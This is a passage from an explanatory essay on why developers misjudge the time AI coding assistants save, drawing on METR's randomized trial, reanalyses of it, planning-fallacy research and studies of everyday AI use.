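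Effort already spent makes this rule hard to follow. After 30 minutes of repair, the developer may feel that deleting the code would waste those minutes. If she adds them to the 60 minutes she would need to write the code by hand, rewriting seems to take 90 minutes, and she will carry on with a repair that she expects to take another 80. After an hour of repair, rewriting seems to take 120 minutes. The longer she goes on, the more attractive continuing becomes, although an overrun should make it less attractive.

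Some of a developer's earlier effort can still be useful. If she now understands the code well, she may be able to finish the repair or rewrite the code more quickly, so she should lower her estimates of the time remaining for both.

People can also stick with an approach because it is already on the screen, as P20 perhaps did with the regular expression. Participant P25 in the study by Tang and colleagues spent a long time working out the details of generated code for a task that was not complex, and said afterwards that next time they might delete all of it and write their own. This is one person's hindsight, and the researchers had asked participants to repair the code, which may have discouraged them from starting again.

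Many developers give up on generated code, so attachment to it is far from universal. Participant P17 in the same study threw out Copilot's layout for a calculator and wrote a new one. *A Large-Scale Survey on the Usability of AI Programming Assistants* (Liang, Yang and Myers, 2024) surveyed 410 developers in January 2023 and found that giving up on generated code was among the most prominent problems they reported. The usual reasons were that the code did the wrong thing or did not meet the project's requirements. To know whether developers give up at the right time, researchers would need to record how long developers tried before giving up and how long the alternative took.

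The option of rewriting faulty code should also limit the effort it takes to fix. *The True Cost of AI Assistance to Programming of Software* (Berry, 2025) proposes a much higher figure. Berry, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, starts from a long-standing estimate that correcting code takes ten times as much effort as writing it correctly. If a quarter of ChatGPT's code is wrong, the corrections should take 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 times as much effort as writing everything by hand. Berry expects the real figure to be higher still, because the old estimate comes from people correcting code that they or their teammates had written.

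For a 60-minute task, this would mean an average of 150 minutes of corrections. But a developer who expected a repair to take ten times as long as a rewrite should rewrite the code instead. If she did so whenever the code was wrong, faults would add an average of 15 minutes per task. She would spend close to the time Berry's figure implies only if she did not foresee how long the repair would take, or if so much other code depended on the faulty part that replacing it meant changing much else. Berry's figure is therefore more useful as a warning about how long misjudged repairs could take than as a prediction for every developer.

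Berry presents the idea as a hypothesis that needs testing, and says that a sound experiment would be very difficult. The most detailed support so far comes from Saranyan Vigraham, an engineering director at Meta, who tracked eight development tasks in which AI did roughly 10% to 80% of the work. Once AI did at least 50% of the work, both the number of bugs and the share of time spent fixing them rose with the AI's share. But as Berry reads it, those tasks also had the most complex logic, so they might have produced more bugs anyway.

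### How developers can complain about a cost they underestimate

Developers know that generated code can be slow to debug. Nearly half of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2025 survey said debugging it took more time. It seems odd that people would underestimate a delay they complain about so often.

According to ADTmag's report, 66% of developers in that survey had encountered solutions that were "almost right", and the separate answer about debugging did not mention expectations. *The Fast and Spurious* (Afroz, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the 66% as having "spent more time debugging than expected", which would be direct evidence of an underestimate if the survey had asked about it.

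A developer can complain about slow repairs and plan for them, yet still underestimate how long they take. The developer in the invented example might become more cautious and allow 60 minutes for each repair, twice the typical time. She would then forecast 39 minutes per task, still below the true average of 51.

Developers often complain about their worst past repairs. A developer can be annoyed for weeks about a repair that took 270 minutes and still expect the next one to take 30, since most do. To forecast well, she would have to add a share of those 270 minutes to her estimate for every task, including the ones that look easy.

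The phrase "almost right" may mislead because it describes how much of the code has to change, not how long the change will take. The developers whom Li and Coblenz observed spent far longer working out what the program was doing than writing the fix. A fault that takes one line to correct can therefore take an hour to understand, and someone who judges the repair of a nearly correct program by the size of the change will expect it to be quick.

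Finally, the developers who complain about long repairs may not be the ones who underestimate them. Afroz and colleagues surveyed 415 practitioners, recruited through open-source communities, about how AI had changed their work. The median ratings were in the "no change" range for both frequent and infrequent users, so the group as a whole did not report a large gain. One respondent wrote that AI does 70% of the work within minutes, but that finishing the rest probably brings the total effort close to what it was without AI, because the code needs thorough review. That person expects to save very little effort, so a long repair would be a surprise only if it made the task slower than doing it by hand.

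## How wrong are developers' time estimates when the times are measured?

In an early 2025 trial reported by Becker and colleagues, METR asked 16 experienced programmers to forecast how long real programming tasks would take them with and without AI, then timed the work. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Their tasks took 19% longer when they could use it, yet afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Because the trial timed whole tasks, it is good evidence that these developers overestimated how much AI helped them, but much weaker evidence that they underestimated the time needed to debug its code.

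### How the trial worked

The developers were regular contributors to large open-source projects. The projects included the main compiler for the Haskell language and scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed tasks they already wanted to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up the larger ones so that most would take no more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. METR then randomly assigned the task to one of these two conditions, usually by a simulated coin flip. Because the assignment came last, developers could not adjust their forecasts to suit the condition or choose easier tasks for one condition.

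The developers completed 136 tasks on which they could use any AI tool or none, and 110 on which they could not use generative AI. Most used Cursor, which by then included a coding agent, mainly with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time but are now far behind. The result describes early-2025 tools used by developers who knew their code unusually well, and is not an estimate for the coding agents of late 2026.

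The developers recorded the time they worked on a change before submitting it for review and the time they spent on revisions the reviewer asked for, and METR added the two together. The total therefore includes some repairs that a laboratory session would miss, since reviewers noticed faults before accepting the code, but it excludes work on faults that surfaced later.

### What people expected

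METR also asked outside experts to predict the result. The experts knew how the trial worked and which projects were involved, and METR offered them up to $50 or $100 for an accurate prediction.

| Estimate | Change in completion time |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' retrospective estimate | −20% |
| 34 experts in economics | −39% |
| 54 experts in machine learning | −38% |
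| Measured | +19% (95% confidence interval +2% to +39%) |

The experts were further off than the developers, so the mistake was not confined to people judging their own work.

The retrospective estimate comes from a single exit-survey question, which asked developers how much AI had changed the time they took across all their tasks. It therefore can't show whether they misjudged every task slightly or a few tasks badly. *Not So Fast* (Newman, 2025) wrongly describes it as an estimate that developers made after each task.

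The forecast and the measured result are 43 percentage points apart. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* adds that tasks took about 56% longer than the developers expected, which is roughly right. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers' forecast implies 76 minutes with it and the measured effect implies 119, which is 57% longer. Rounding could easily explain the one-point difference. But this calculation assumes that the developers correctly estimated how long the task would take without AI.

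### Were the forecasts without AI any better?

The average times follow from other figures that Becker and colleagues report. Tasks took 2.0 hours on average, and the raw average was 34% higher on tasks where developers could use AI. If x is the average time without AI in minutes, then:

(110 × x + 136 × 1.34x) ÷ 246 = 120

This gives about 101 minutes without AI and 135 with it. Each could be off by about 3% because the 2.0 hours is rounded.

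| | Average forecast | Average time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks without AI | 106 min | about 101 min | about 5% shorter than forecast |
| Tasks with AI allowed | 87 min | about 135 min | about 55% longer than forecast |

So on average, the developers were close to right about how long their work takes by hand. Nearly all of the error was in their forecasts for working with AI. The second row also supports the 56% figure, because it compares forecasts and times for the same tasks and assumes nothing about work by hand.

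Individual forecasts were less accurate than the averages. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring these correlations shows that the forecasts account for about 35% of the variation in actual times without AI and 41% with it. Developers could predict fairly well which tasks would be long, but they were poor at predicting how long a particular task would take.

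A correlation also doesn't show whether forecasts are too low overall. The forecasts with AI could correlate slightly better with the actual times than the others do and still be much too low.

One participant maintains jsdom, a project that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. With AI allowed, this developer estimated 30 minutes for an investigation into slow tests that took 4 hours 7 minutes, and an hour for a large batch of new tests that took 4 hours 20 minutes. Without AI, the same developer estimated 20 minutes for a bug fix that took 6, and 60 minutes for a job that took 90.

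The developers also had some idea of where AI would help. Becker and colleagues sorted the tasks by how much time the developers had expected to save. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had expected to save at least a third of their time. On the other tasks, the slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank. Even on the tasks with the highest expected savings, breaking even would have fallen far short of what the developers expected. Comparisons like this divide a small trial into smaller parts, and METR warns against relying on any single comparison.

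### From 34% to 19%

Comparing the raw averages gives a slowdown of 34%, much larger than the published 19%, partly because the AI-allowed tasks happened to be harder. Before anyone knew which tasks would allow AI, the developers had forecast that those tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI and the others 106. Random assignment often produces a gap of that size (p = 0.28), but the gap makes the raw slowdown too large.

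METR corrected for this with a regression, a method that in this case compares tasks with similar forecasts:

log(actual time) = a + b × AI + d × log(forecast without AI) + error

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use AI on the task and 0 otherwise. The baseline is a, d describes how actual times rise with the forecast, and the error term covers everything else that affects how long a task takes. Because the formula uses logarithms, allowing AI changes the completion time by a percentage, e^b − 1, rather than by a fixed number of minutes.

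The estimate of b is about 0.172, and e^0.172 is 1.19, which is the 19% slowdown. The standard error of b is 0.080, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.015 to 0.329, which converts to a slowdown of 2% to 39%.

The estimate measures the effect of being allowed to use AI. In about 16% of the labeled recordings of AI-allowed tasks, the developer never prompted a model. AI probably made little difference on those tasks, so the slowdown on tasks where developers used it may have been somewhat larger.

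METR calculated the slowdown from using AI in many ways. Screen recording lengths gave a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from the times developers reported for the same tasks. About one task in nine had not been through review by the end of the study, so METR filled in the missing revision time with an average. Replacing that average with extreme assumptions in either direction changed the slowdown only to 14% or 23%. Developers who finished all their assigned tasks were 21% slower with AI.

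### How certain is the slowdown?

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) used METR's released data to reproduce the published result exactly, then calculated three other summaries of the same 246 tasks. The intervals in the table come from a method that leaves out one developer at a time, which suits a trial with so few people.

| What the figure describes | Unadjusted | Adjusted for difficulty |
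|---|---|---|
| Typical percentage change per task | +23% (+1% to +50%) | +19% (−0.2% to +42%) |
| Change in total hours | +34% (+9% to +64%) | +24% (+0.4% to +53%) |

Adjusting for difficulty reduces the 34% only to 24%. The further drop to 19% occurs because METR's regression estimates the change on a typical task, counting every task equally. The second row gives long tasks more weight, so it shows how many more hours the whole batch of work took.

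The two adjusted figures differ mainly because times varied more with AI. On the logarithmic scale, the spread left over after adjusting for the forecasts was 0.66 with AI and 0.60 without (these are standard deviations). If times follow the usual bell curve on that scale, the change in total hours is:

1.188 × e^((0.66² − 0.60²) ÷ 2) − 1 = 0.23

That is a 23% increase, close to the 24% in the table. The difference in spread is small, but occasional very long repairs would produce a difference in the same direction. Other things, such as a long run of failed prompts, could too, and the recorded times do not show what the developer was doing.

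With Lijo's method, the interval for METR's own summary just includes zero. Lijo treats this as a sign that the result depends on the method, not that METR was wrong. The trial was small for an effect of this size. Lijo calculates that it had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 25%, and that detecting a 10% change as reliably would take about 1,350 tasks.

The evidence that developers overestimated AI's benefit is far stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. At the lower end of Lijo's interval, AI made almost no difference to how long the work took, but the developers had forecast a 24% saving. Even if the slowdown was a fluke, they expected to save much more time than they did.

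AI could have sped up most tasks even though it slowed developers down on average. METR estimates that 75% of the developers were slower with AI, but nobody did the same task both with and without it. Suppose two tasks took 60 and 120 minutes with AI, and two similar tasks took 50 and 100 minutes without it. If the 60-minute task would have taken 50 minutes by hand and the 120-minute task 100, AI helped on neither. If the 60-minute task would have taken 100 minutes by hand and the 120-minute task 50, AI saved 40 minutes on the first and added 70 to the second. Applying this reasoning to METR's data, Lijo finds that AI could have helped on between 3% and 82% of the tasks.

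Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, raises the more basic objection that the analysis assumes using AI on one task does not affect how long another takes. But each developer did tasks both with and without AI, chose their order, and sometimes worked on several at once. Learning about the code during a slow task with AI might speed up a later task without it, making AI look worse than it was. A frustrating session with AI could also tire the developer and slow down a later task without it, making AI look better than it was. Neither METR's interval nor Lijo's accounts for these effects.

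The choice of tasks may also have made AI look less useful than it was in the developers' ordinary work. A second participant, writing in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, did not submit tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI, or large, open-ended projects, on which AI might have saved more time. METR (2026) reports selection problems in its later experiment too. Task selection explains much less of the forecasting error, because the developers made their forecasts for the tasks they did submit.

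Some developers also used AI more than they normally would. According to Newman, only 70 of the 246 tasks came from developers who said they had used it normally. The others said they had been experimenting with AI or using it as much as possible. AI slowed down the developers who used it normally less than the others, though it did not speed them up. METR considers the evidence on this point unclear.

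Hourly pay could have given developers less reason to hurry. Joel Becker, one of the trial's two lead researchers, says in a talk, *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality* (Becker, 2025), that nothing in the recordings persuaded him this was happening. Hourly pay also applied to tasks both with and without AI, so it could explain the result only if it slowed developers more when they had AI.

### Did debugging cause the overrun?

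Tasks with AI allowed took about 48 minutes longer than forecast (135 minutes instead of 87). If the forecasts were too low because developers overlooked the time needed to debug generated code, debugging should account for much of the extra time.

METR paid people to watch screen recordings and label what the developer was doing, to within about ten seconds. The analysis uses 74 recordings, 44 from tasks where AI was allowed. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and spent some of that time prompting, waiting and reviewing the output instead. They also had more idle time.

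Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time on these tasks, and waiting for it took about 4%. On a 135-minute task, that would be about 12 minutes of review and cleanup and 5 minutes of waiting. Developers also spent more time on revisions after a colleague's review, averaging 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, but the difference is not statistically significant. Lijo's interval for it runs from about half a minute less with AI to 12 minutes more.

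Together these come to about 22 or 23 minutes, less than half of the overrun. Forgetting about checking and cleaning up could explain all of that time only if the developers' forecasts included no time for either.

Labelers recorded testing and debugging as a separate category. Newman adjusted the published percentages for the longer task times with AI and concluded that developers spent roughly the same amount of time on testing and debugging with and without it. *Study finds AI tools made open source software developers 19 percent slower*, a news story, reports that this time fell with AI. Neither account describes an increase, so on this evidence, time spent on what the labelers called debugging does not explain why developers took longer with AI.

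Repairs could still have taken much of the time, because no single label covers all of them. Asking the assistant to fix its own mistake counts as prompting, rewriting a faulty line counts as writing code, and reading the output to find the cause of a failure could count as reviewing. The total for testing and debugging could also have stayed the same if developers made fewer mistakes of their own but had to fix more of the assistant's.

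The labeled recordings are also a poor sample for finding long repairs. The 74 recordings total 84 hours, an average of 68 minutes each, while the average task in the trial took two hours. METR had the shorter recordings labeled first to get through more of them, and Newman reports that many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing as a result. If a few very long repairs caused much of the overrun, they would probably be among the missing tasks.

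Developers' reports to METR suggest that they rejected much of the generated code without trying to repair it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the assistant's suggestions in Cursor. For each one they rejected, they still spent time writing the prompt, waiting, and reading or testing the result. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all the changes and wrote the code by hand.

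All of the developers said they had to modify the code they accepted, and 56% said they often made major changes. Some of these changes were repairs. One developer said the assistant had made odd edits elsewhere in the code that "cost me time to find and remove". Other changes were stylistic, such as following a project's conventions or simplifying code that already worked.

The jsdom developer spent much of the time prompting and checking. The agents did not follow conventions visible in neighboring files, so the developer had to keep reading their output and rewording the prompt. Sometimes this produced three or four good tests in a row before the agent went wrong and the session had to be restarted. Agents also got stuck in loops over simple errors from the project's automatic style checker. A developer in this position can finish hours late even after estimating every repair correctly,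 as in the earlier invented example where prompting overran.

*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* attributes the developers' slowdown with AI to reviewing, debugging and integrating generated code, which took longer than they saved by not writing it. This is plausible, but METR's data don't establish it. In his talk, Becker says that the recordings point to several factors but don't show how much each one contributed to the slowdown. One is that experts often know the solution already and only have to type it, so explaining the task to an assistant is extra work. Another is unreliable code. Becker suggests that an assistant might have to be right 95–99% of the time before developers could accept its code without much checking, though the trial did not test this.

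Better recordings would still not show whether developers underestimated repair time, because METR asked them to forecast only whole tasks. The recordings could show that repairs took 40 minutes, but not that the developer had expected 10. Nate Rush, the trial's other lead researcher, was also cautious when Davison asked him why the developers misjudged AI's effect. In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, he calls this a question "that our work does not fully speak to".

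### When developers expect too little

In the Copilot trial mentioned earlier, programmers made the opposite mistake. Peng and colleagues (2023) recruited them through the freelancing site Upwork and asked them to write a simple web server in JavaScript. They put their gain at about 35% but finished in 55.8% less time.

Even that underestimate is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved runs from 21% to 89%, so the true saving could have been at or below the programmers' estimate of 35%. Their estimate may also refer to speed rather than time, in which case it means about 26% less time for the same work (1 ÷ 1.35 is 0.74). Either way, the estimate was below the measured saving.

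*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* attributes the difference between the two trials to the tasks. The web server was small and self-contained, and the programmers could see the automatic tests it had to pass, so they could check the code mostly by running those tests. In METR's trial, a change had to fit into a large body of existing code and satisfy a reviewer. Developers often had to judge it against things nobody had written down, such as the need for an odd-looking line that keeps the software working with old data.

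AI similarly slowed developers in METR's trial more on the kinds of task they rated themselves expert in than on unfamiliar ones. One developer, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a developer saves or shares changes) for the first time, thought the work would have taken three hours longer without AI. Experts have less to gain from help, so AI saves them less time to offset the time they spend prompting and checking.

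This explains why AI helped in one trial and not in the other, but not why people misjudged both results. They were wrong in opposite directions because their estimates differed much less than the results did. The estimated saving was about 35% in the first trial and 24% in the second, a difference of 11 percentage points. Measured time fell by 56% in the first and rose by 19% in the second, a difference of 75 points. Anyone who expects to save between a quarter and a third of their time on every task will underestimate the saving on an easy task with good tests and overestimate it in a large project they know well.

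Two trials, with different tools and different kinds of programmers, are not enough to show that people estimate this way. METR's developers expected more from AI on some tasks than on others, and they were partly right about which. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* concludes that expectations of AI consistently exceed the results, which is hard to reconcile with the Copilot trial. Developers can overestimate or underestimate an assistant, and their impressions from small, well-tested programs may be a poor basis for a forecast on a large project.

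## Is this ordinary optimism about time, and why does experience not correct it?

Ordinary optimism about time does not seem to explain the mistaken forecasts in METR's trial on its own. People misjudged how much time their work would take well before AI could write code, but ordinary optimism should affect all of a person's forecasts, including those for work done by hand. In METR's trial and in a 2026 study of everyday tasks, people estimated the time for work by hand about right on average and were badly wrong only when they forecast work with AI.

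### The planning fallacy

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) coined the term "planning fallacy" for the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take, even after seeing earlier projects run late. They cite a study of engineers who were too optimistic about repairs to power stations. They blame the "internal approach" to prediction, in which the planner thinks through the steps and difficulties of the task at hand. A planner using an external approach would instead ask how long similar projects usually take.

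The internal approach goes wrong partly because small risks add up. A building is finished on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes or bad weather. Suppose each of ten independent problems has a 5% chance of delaying a project. The chance of at least one delay is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, yet a planner who considers the problems one at a time can reasonably dismiss each as unlikely. Kahneman and Tversky add that planners who allow extra time for problems usually allow too little, because they start from the original estimate and don't move far enough from it.

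In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students who were finishing a thesis to predict as accurately as possible when they would hand it in. The 33 who finished during the study had predicted an average of 33.9 days but took 55.5. Fewer than a third of the 37 finished by the date they had predicted. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half of them finished by that date.

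In another of their experiments, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish their coursework. About 71% of their thoughts were about plans for finishing it, 3% were about what might go wrong, and 7% were about how earlier work had gone.

These forecasts were for calendar dates, which students can miss by starting late or being interrupted even if they judge the hours of work correctly. Trials of coding assistants mostly measure working time. A developer who promises a feature by Friday could misjudge both the working time and the delays, but METR's results only show the error in working time.

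### Overruns in software projects

In *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*, a review reprinted by InfoQ, Magne Jørgensen puts the average overrun on software projects at about 30% and finds little improvement since the 1980s. Underestimates are most common where suppliers compete on price, because a client who picks a low bid is likely to pick a supplier who has underestimated the work. Estimates for software that companies develop in-house show no such tendency and may even be too high.

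Forecasting bias also depends on the size of the job. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018), in *Time Predictions*, reviewed studies from many fields and found no general tendency to underestimate time. Forecasts for small software tasks were unbiased or too long, while projects of at least 100 working hours overran by a median of about 20%. Tasks in METR's trial took about two hours on average, so this research suggests that forecasts should have been roughly unbiased. They were for work by hand, but when AI was allowed, tasks took 55% longer than forecast, which the earlier research gives no reason to expect.

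Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen also point out that people are more likely to start a project when they are optimistic about how long it will take. The same could happen when a developer decides whether to use an assistant. Suppose the assistant would not change how long any of her tasks take, but she expects it to save 20 minutes on half of them and add 20 minutes to the other half. Her guesses are right on average, but if she uses the assistant only where she expects it to help, she will expect to save 20 minutes every time and save nothing. METR ruled out this effect by choosing at random which tasks allowed AI, but it could add to developers' errors in ordinary work.

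### What ordinary optimism would predict

General optimism about time does not by itself make AI look too good. Suppose a developer's forecasts are always the same fraction, k, of the time her work really takes. Then:

predicted saving = k × time by hand − k × time with AI = k × actual saving

If k is below 1, she underestimates the minutes saved but gets the percentage right, like the earlier developer whose forecasts were both 20% too low. If AI slows her down, she will still expect a delay, but a shorter one than she gets.

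A developer overestimates the percentage of time AI will save only if she is more optimistic about work with AI than about work by hand. METR's developers showed this difference, with an average forecast of about 105% of the actual time for work by hand and 64% for work with AI.

The planning fallacy is also hard to apply to the outside experts in METR's trial. It seems to be mainly a mistake about one's own work, since Buehler and colleagues found that people tended to predict that others would finish a task later than they did. METR's experts were predicting how AI would affect other people's work, and they were even more optimistic than the developers. The comparison is loose because they were estimating a tool's effect rather than a finishing date, but optimism about their own work cannot explain their mistake.

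A broader version of the planning fallacy fits better. Kahneman and Tversky argue that people neglect past cases more when the present one seems unique. A developer who has written code by hand for ten years can compare a new task with many similar ones. She has few such comparisons for a new AI assistant, so she may instead imagine the work going as it should, from writing a prompt to getting the code to checking it. Her forecasts would then be realistic for work done by hand and too short for work done with AI, as METR found. But if unfamiliarity is the cause, people should be similarly optimistic about other kinds of help they have rarely used.

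### The speedup illusion in everyday tasks

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, compared what people expect from AI with what they expect from human help. They ran three preregistered studies, with plans recorded before data collection, on 2,691 participants in total. The 24 tasks were things people ask chatbots to do, such as adding 27 and 56, finding another word for "enjoy" or summarizing an article in one sentence. Each took less than five minutes by hand, and none involved programming. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

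In the second study, 600 people read the tasks and predicted how much time and effort they would take. The researchers randomly assigned a second sample of 1,001, which included some of the same people, to do the tasks by hand or with the chatbot. Participants rated effort from 1 to 7 on a standard questionnaire.

| | Predicted time | Actual time | Predicted effort | Actual effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
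| By hand | 99.0 s | 93.7 s | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| With AI | 43.3 s | 86.2 s | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Saving | 55.7 s | 7.5 s | 0.90 | 0.62 |

Yu and colleagues express the speedup illusion as a formula:

predicted time by hand − predicted time with AI > actual time by hand − actual time with AI

Participants expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds, but it saved 7.5, which is not statistically distinguishable from no saving. Their time predictions were fairly accurate for working by hand, but tasks with AI took twice as long as they predicted. For effort, they correctly predicted how little AI would require but overestimated how hard the tasks would be without it.

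AI's effect also differed between easy and harder tasks. It made the easy ones 10 seconds slower. If both kinds counted equally toward the average, AI must have saved about 25 seconds on the harder ones.

Some of the people making predictions imagined getting help from another participant, described as highly intelligent, instead of from AI. They expected this to cut the time by only about 11 seconds, from 94 to 83.2. Few of them can have had much practice giving sums to an intelligent stranger, so unfamiliarity alone does not seem to explain the large saving people expected from AI. But the researchers did not time anyone working with a human helper, so nobody knows whether this forecast was more accurate than the one for AI.

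Such high expectations may come partly from what people have heard about AI. In a review, Jørgensen warns that estimators who know a client's budget or hopes tend to produce figures close to them without noticing. A developer who has read that AI doubles programmers' speed might start from that figure and adjust it too little. This would also help explain why METR's outside experts were wrong in the same direction as its developers, but neither METR nor Yu and colleagues tested this explanation.

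The tasks were very short, so the accurate forecasts for work done by hand are less informative about longer work. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, found that people tend to overestimate tasks of under two minutes and underestimate longer ones. With hour-long tasks, participants might therefore have been too optimistic about work done by hand as well. But the same finding makes the forecasts for work with AI more surprising, because participants greatly underestimated tasks of a length that people usually overestimate.

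### How far this carries over to coding

The participants in these studies had almost nothing to debug. Yu and colleagues discarded wrong and poor answers before analyzing the times in the second study, but these made up only 2.3% of the answers given with AI. Participants spent an average of 48.7 seconds prompting and 37.6 seconds dealing with the reply. Prompting alone took longer than the 43.3 seconds people had predicted for the whole task.

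People can greatly overestimate how much AI saves them even when there are no repairs to underestimate, so a large overestimate of the speedup among developers does not by itself show that they overlooked debugging.

The error is unlikely to be the same size in programming. Forty-nine seconds of prompting more than cancels out the benefit of AI on a sum that takes half a minute, but it matters little on a two-hour task unless the developer has to prompt repeatedly. Writing a long product review, one of the harder tasks, was 89 seconds faster with AI. An assistant can also do more in programming, and go wrong in more ways. In both studies, forecasts were about right for work done by hand and much too short for work done with AI. This pattern is more convincing because it appeared in such different kinds of work.

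The first study found that people also underestimate how often they will use AI. When 498 participants could choose whether to ask the chatbot for help with each of four tasks, they did so 47% of the time, while the people making predictions had said they would prefer AI for 33% of the tasks. On easy tasks the figures were 38% and 20%. Using AI saved no measurable time. Some participants only wanted to double-check an answer or were curious, and the choices and predictions came from different samples, so the study can't show that any one person misjudged their own habits. If developers behave similarly, someone who plans to use an assistant only for the hard parts may also prompt it for edits they could type in seconds.

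### What using AI does to the belief

In the third study, using AI strengthened this mistake, at least over a few minutes. Some of the 592 participants had to do two tasks with AI, and others had to do two by hand. Everyone then chose how to do two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started by hand.

Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that the tasks were faster to do by hand. People in both groups generally agreed, but those who had started with AI agreed less. Their answers were less accurate, since participants who used AI on these easy tasks took about seven seconds longer than those who did not. Yu and colleagues describe this as a stronger speedup illusion, although they measured agreement with a statement rather than predicted times.

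There are less worrying explanations. The researchers acknowledge that participants may simply have kept doing what they had been doing. Some had also started with harder tasks, on which AI can save time, and may have applied that sensible lesson to tasks where it did not hold. Two tasks also provide very little experience. But METR's developers had far more, from many hours of real work, and still believed at the end that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

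### Experience without a comparison

Experience corrects a belief only if it shows that the belief is wrong. A developer who forecasts 50 minutes with AI and takes 80 can see that her forecast was too short, but she still has to guess how long the task would have taken without AI. If it would have taken 70 minutes and she guesses 120, she will conclude that AI saved her 40 minutes, when it added 10.

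The overrun may even make the assistant look better. After 80 difficult minutes, the developer may decide that the task was harder than it first appeared and also raise her estimate of how long it would have taken by hand. She has then learned about the task but not about the tool. Writing down an estimate of the time by hand before starting would limit this, but only if she went back to check it.

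People also explain bad experiences away. Buehler and colleagues asked students to recall a time when they had finished a project late and a time when a friend had. The students gave more temporary and more specific reasons for their own lateness than for their friend's. In a later experiment, some students recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished (about a day before, on average) just before predicting when they would finish a new assignment. They still expected to finish in 5.3 days and took 6.3. The bias disappeared among students who had to work out what their past meant for the new assignment.

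A developer who loses an afternoon to a bad repair has excuses of the same kind: the prompt was vague, that part of the project is unusually messy, or the model was old. The excuse about the model is often reasonable, because developers get new models every few months and last year's failures may not happen again. But a developer can also use it to discount all her past experience, which leaves her with nothing to base a forecast on.

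### Memory, effort and costs that come later

Kahneman and Tversky assume that people have useful memories of past tasks but neglect them. In 2005 the psychologists Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie proposed instead that people do consult their memories but remember past tasks as shorter than they were. Roy and Christenfeld's later results fit this explanation, since remembered and predicted times were wrong in the same direction. *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration* (Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld, 2008) also found in three experiments that people predicted better when given measured times, either their own or other people's.

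Like general optimism, a memory bias that applied equally to all work would not distort the comparison between working with and without AI. If a developer remembers all her work as 20% shorter than it was, she will still be right about the percentage AI saved. To believe AI saved them 20%, METR's developers would have had to remember 119 minutes with AI as 80, about a third too short, while correctly remembering that such a task takes 100 minutes by hand. Developers might remember the two kinds of work differently, for instance if waiting for an assistant is less memorable than typing, but these experiments did not compare them. Biased memory also cannot explain why people expect too much of AI before they have used it, because they have no work with AI to misremember.

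People may mistake lower effort for shorter time. In the second study by Yu and colleagues, AI reduced the effort people reported on 17 of the 24 tasks but made only six of them faster. Anyone who judged time by how hard they had worked would have concluded that AI sped up most of the tasks. But in the third study, using AI changed participants' beliefs about time without significantly changing their beliefs about effort. If a feeling of ease caused the belief about speed, both should probably have changed.

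The person making the estimate never sees some of the time that others spend on the code. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commit*, interviewed 11 developers and managers at the bank BNY Mellon about GitHub Copilot. One described junior developers submitting code optimized for the wrong things, which others then had to spend time fixing. Another wondered how thoroughly junior engineers were testing their work. A third said that someone who wrote most of the code knows exactly where to look when it fails in use. These are impressions from a few people at one company, and nobody measured the hours. But if an assistant saves a developer 30 minutes and adds 40 minutes to her reviewer's work, she can truthfully report a saving while the team loses time. She won't learn about the extra 40 minutes unless the reviewer complains.

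### Trading speed for ease

Developers may also use assistants for reasons other than speed. Someone who knows that work takes as long or longer with AI, but uses it because it makes the work more pleasant, isn't making a mistake. After METR's trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, which makes sense if they valued something besides time.

The survey that Chen and colleagues ran at BNY Mellon suggests that developers' satisfaction with Copilot is only weakly related to the time they think it saves them. Of the almost 3,000 who responded, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, yet about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week, which is under 2.5% of a 40-hour week. Nearly 400 were very satisfied although they reported saving no more than half an hour, and more than 100 reported saving at least two hours but were neutral or dissatisfied. The correlation between satisfaction and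 reported savings was 0.34, so the savings account for only about 12% of the variation in satisfaction.

Developers seem to have liked Copilot for other reasons too. In interviews, several said they could now solve problems without interrupting colleagues or searching Stack Overflow, and one compared using Copilot to working with a colleague. Others found it frustrating, including one who had to ask the same question four or five times to get a correct answer.

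Developers' satisfaction with Copilot is therefore poor evidence that they overestimate how much it speeds them up. Most of these developers liked Copilot and did not claim that it saved them much time. Their estimates could still be too high, since the survey recorded only what they believed. It also let engineers skip questions that didn't seem relevant, so people who had tried Copilot and given up on it may be underrepresented.

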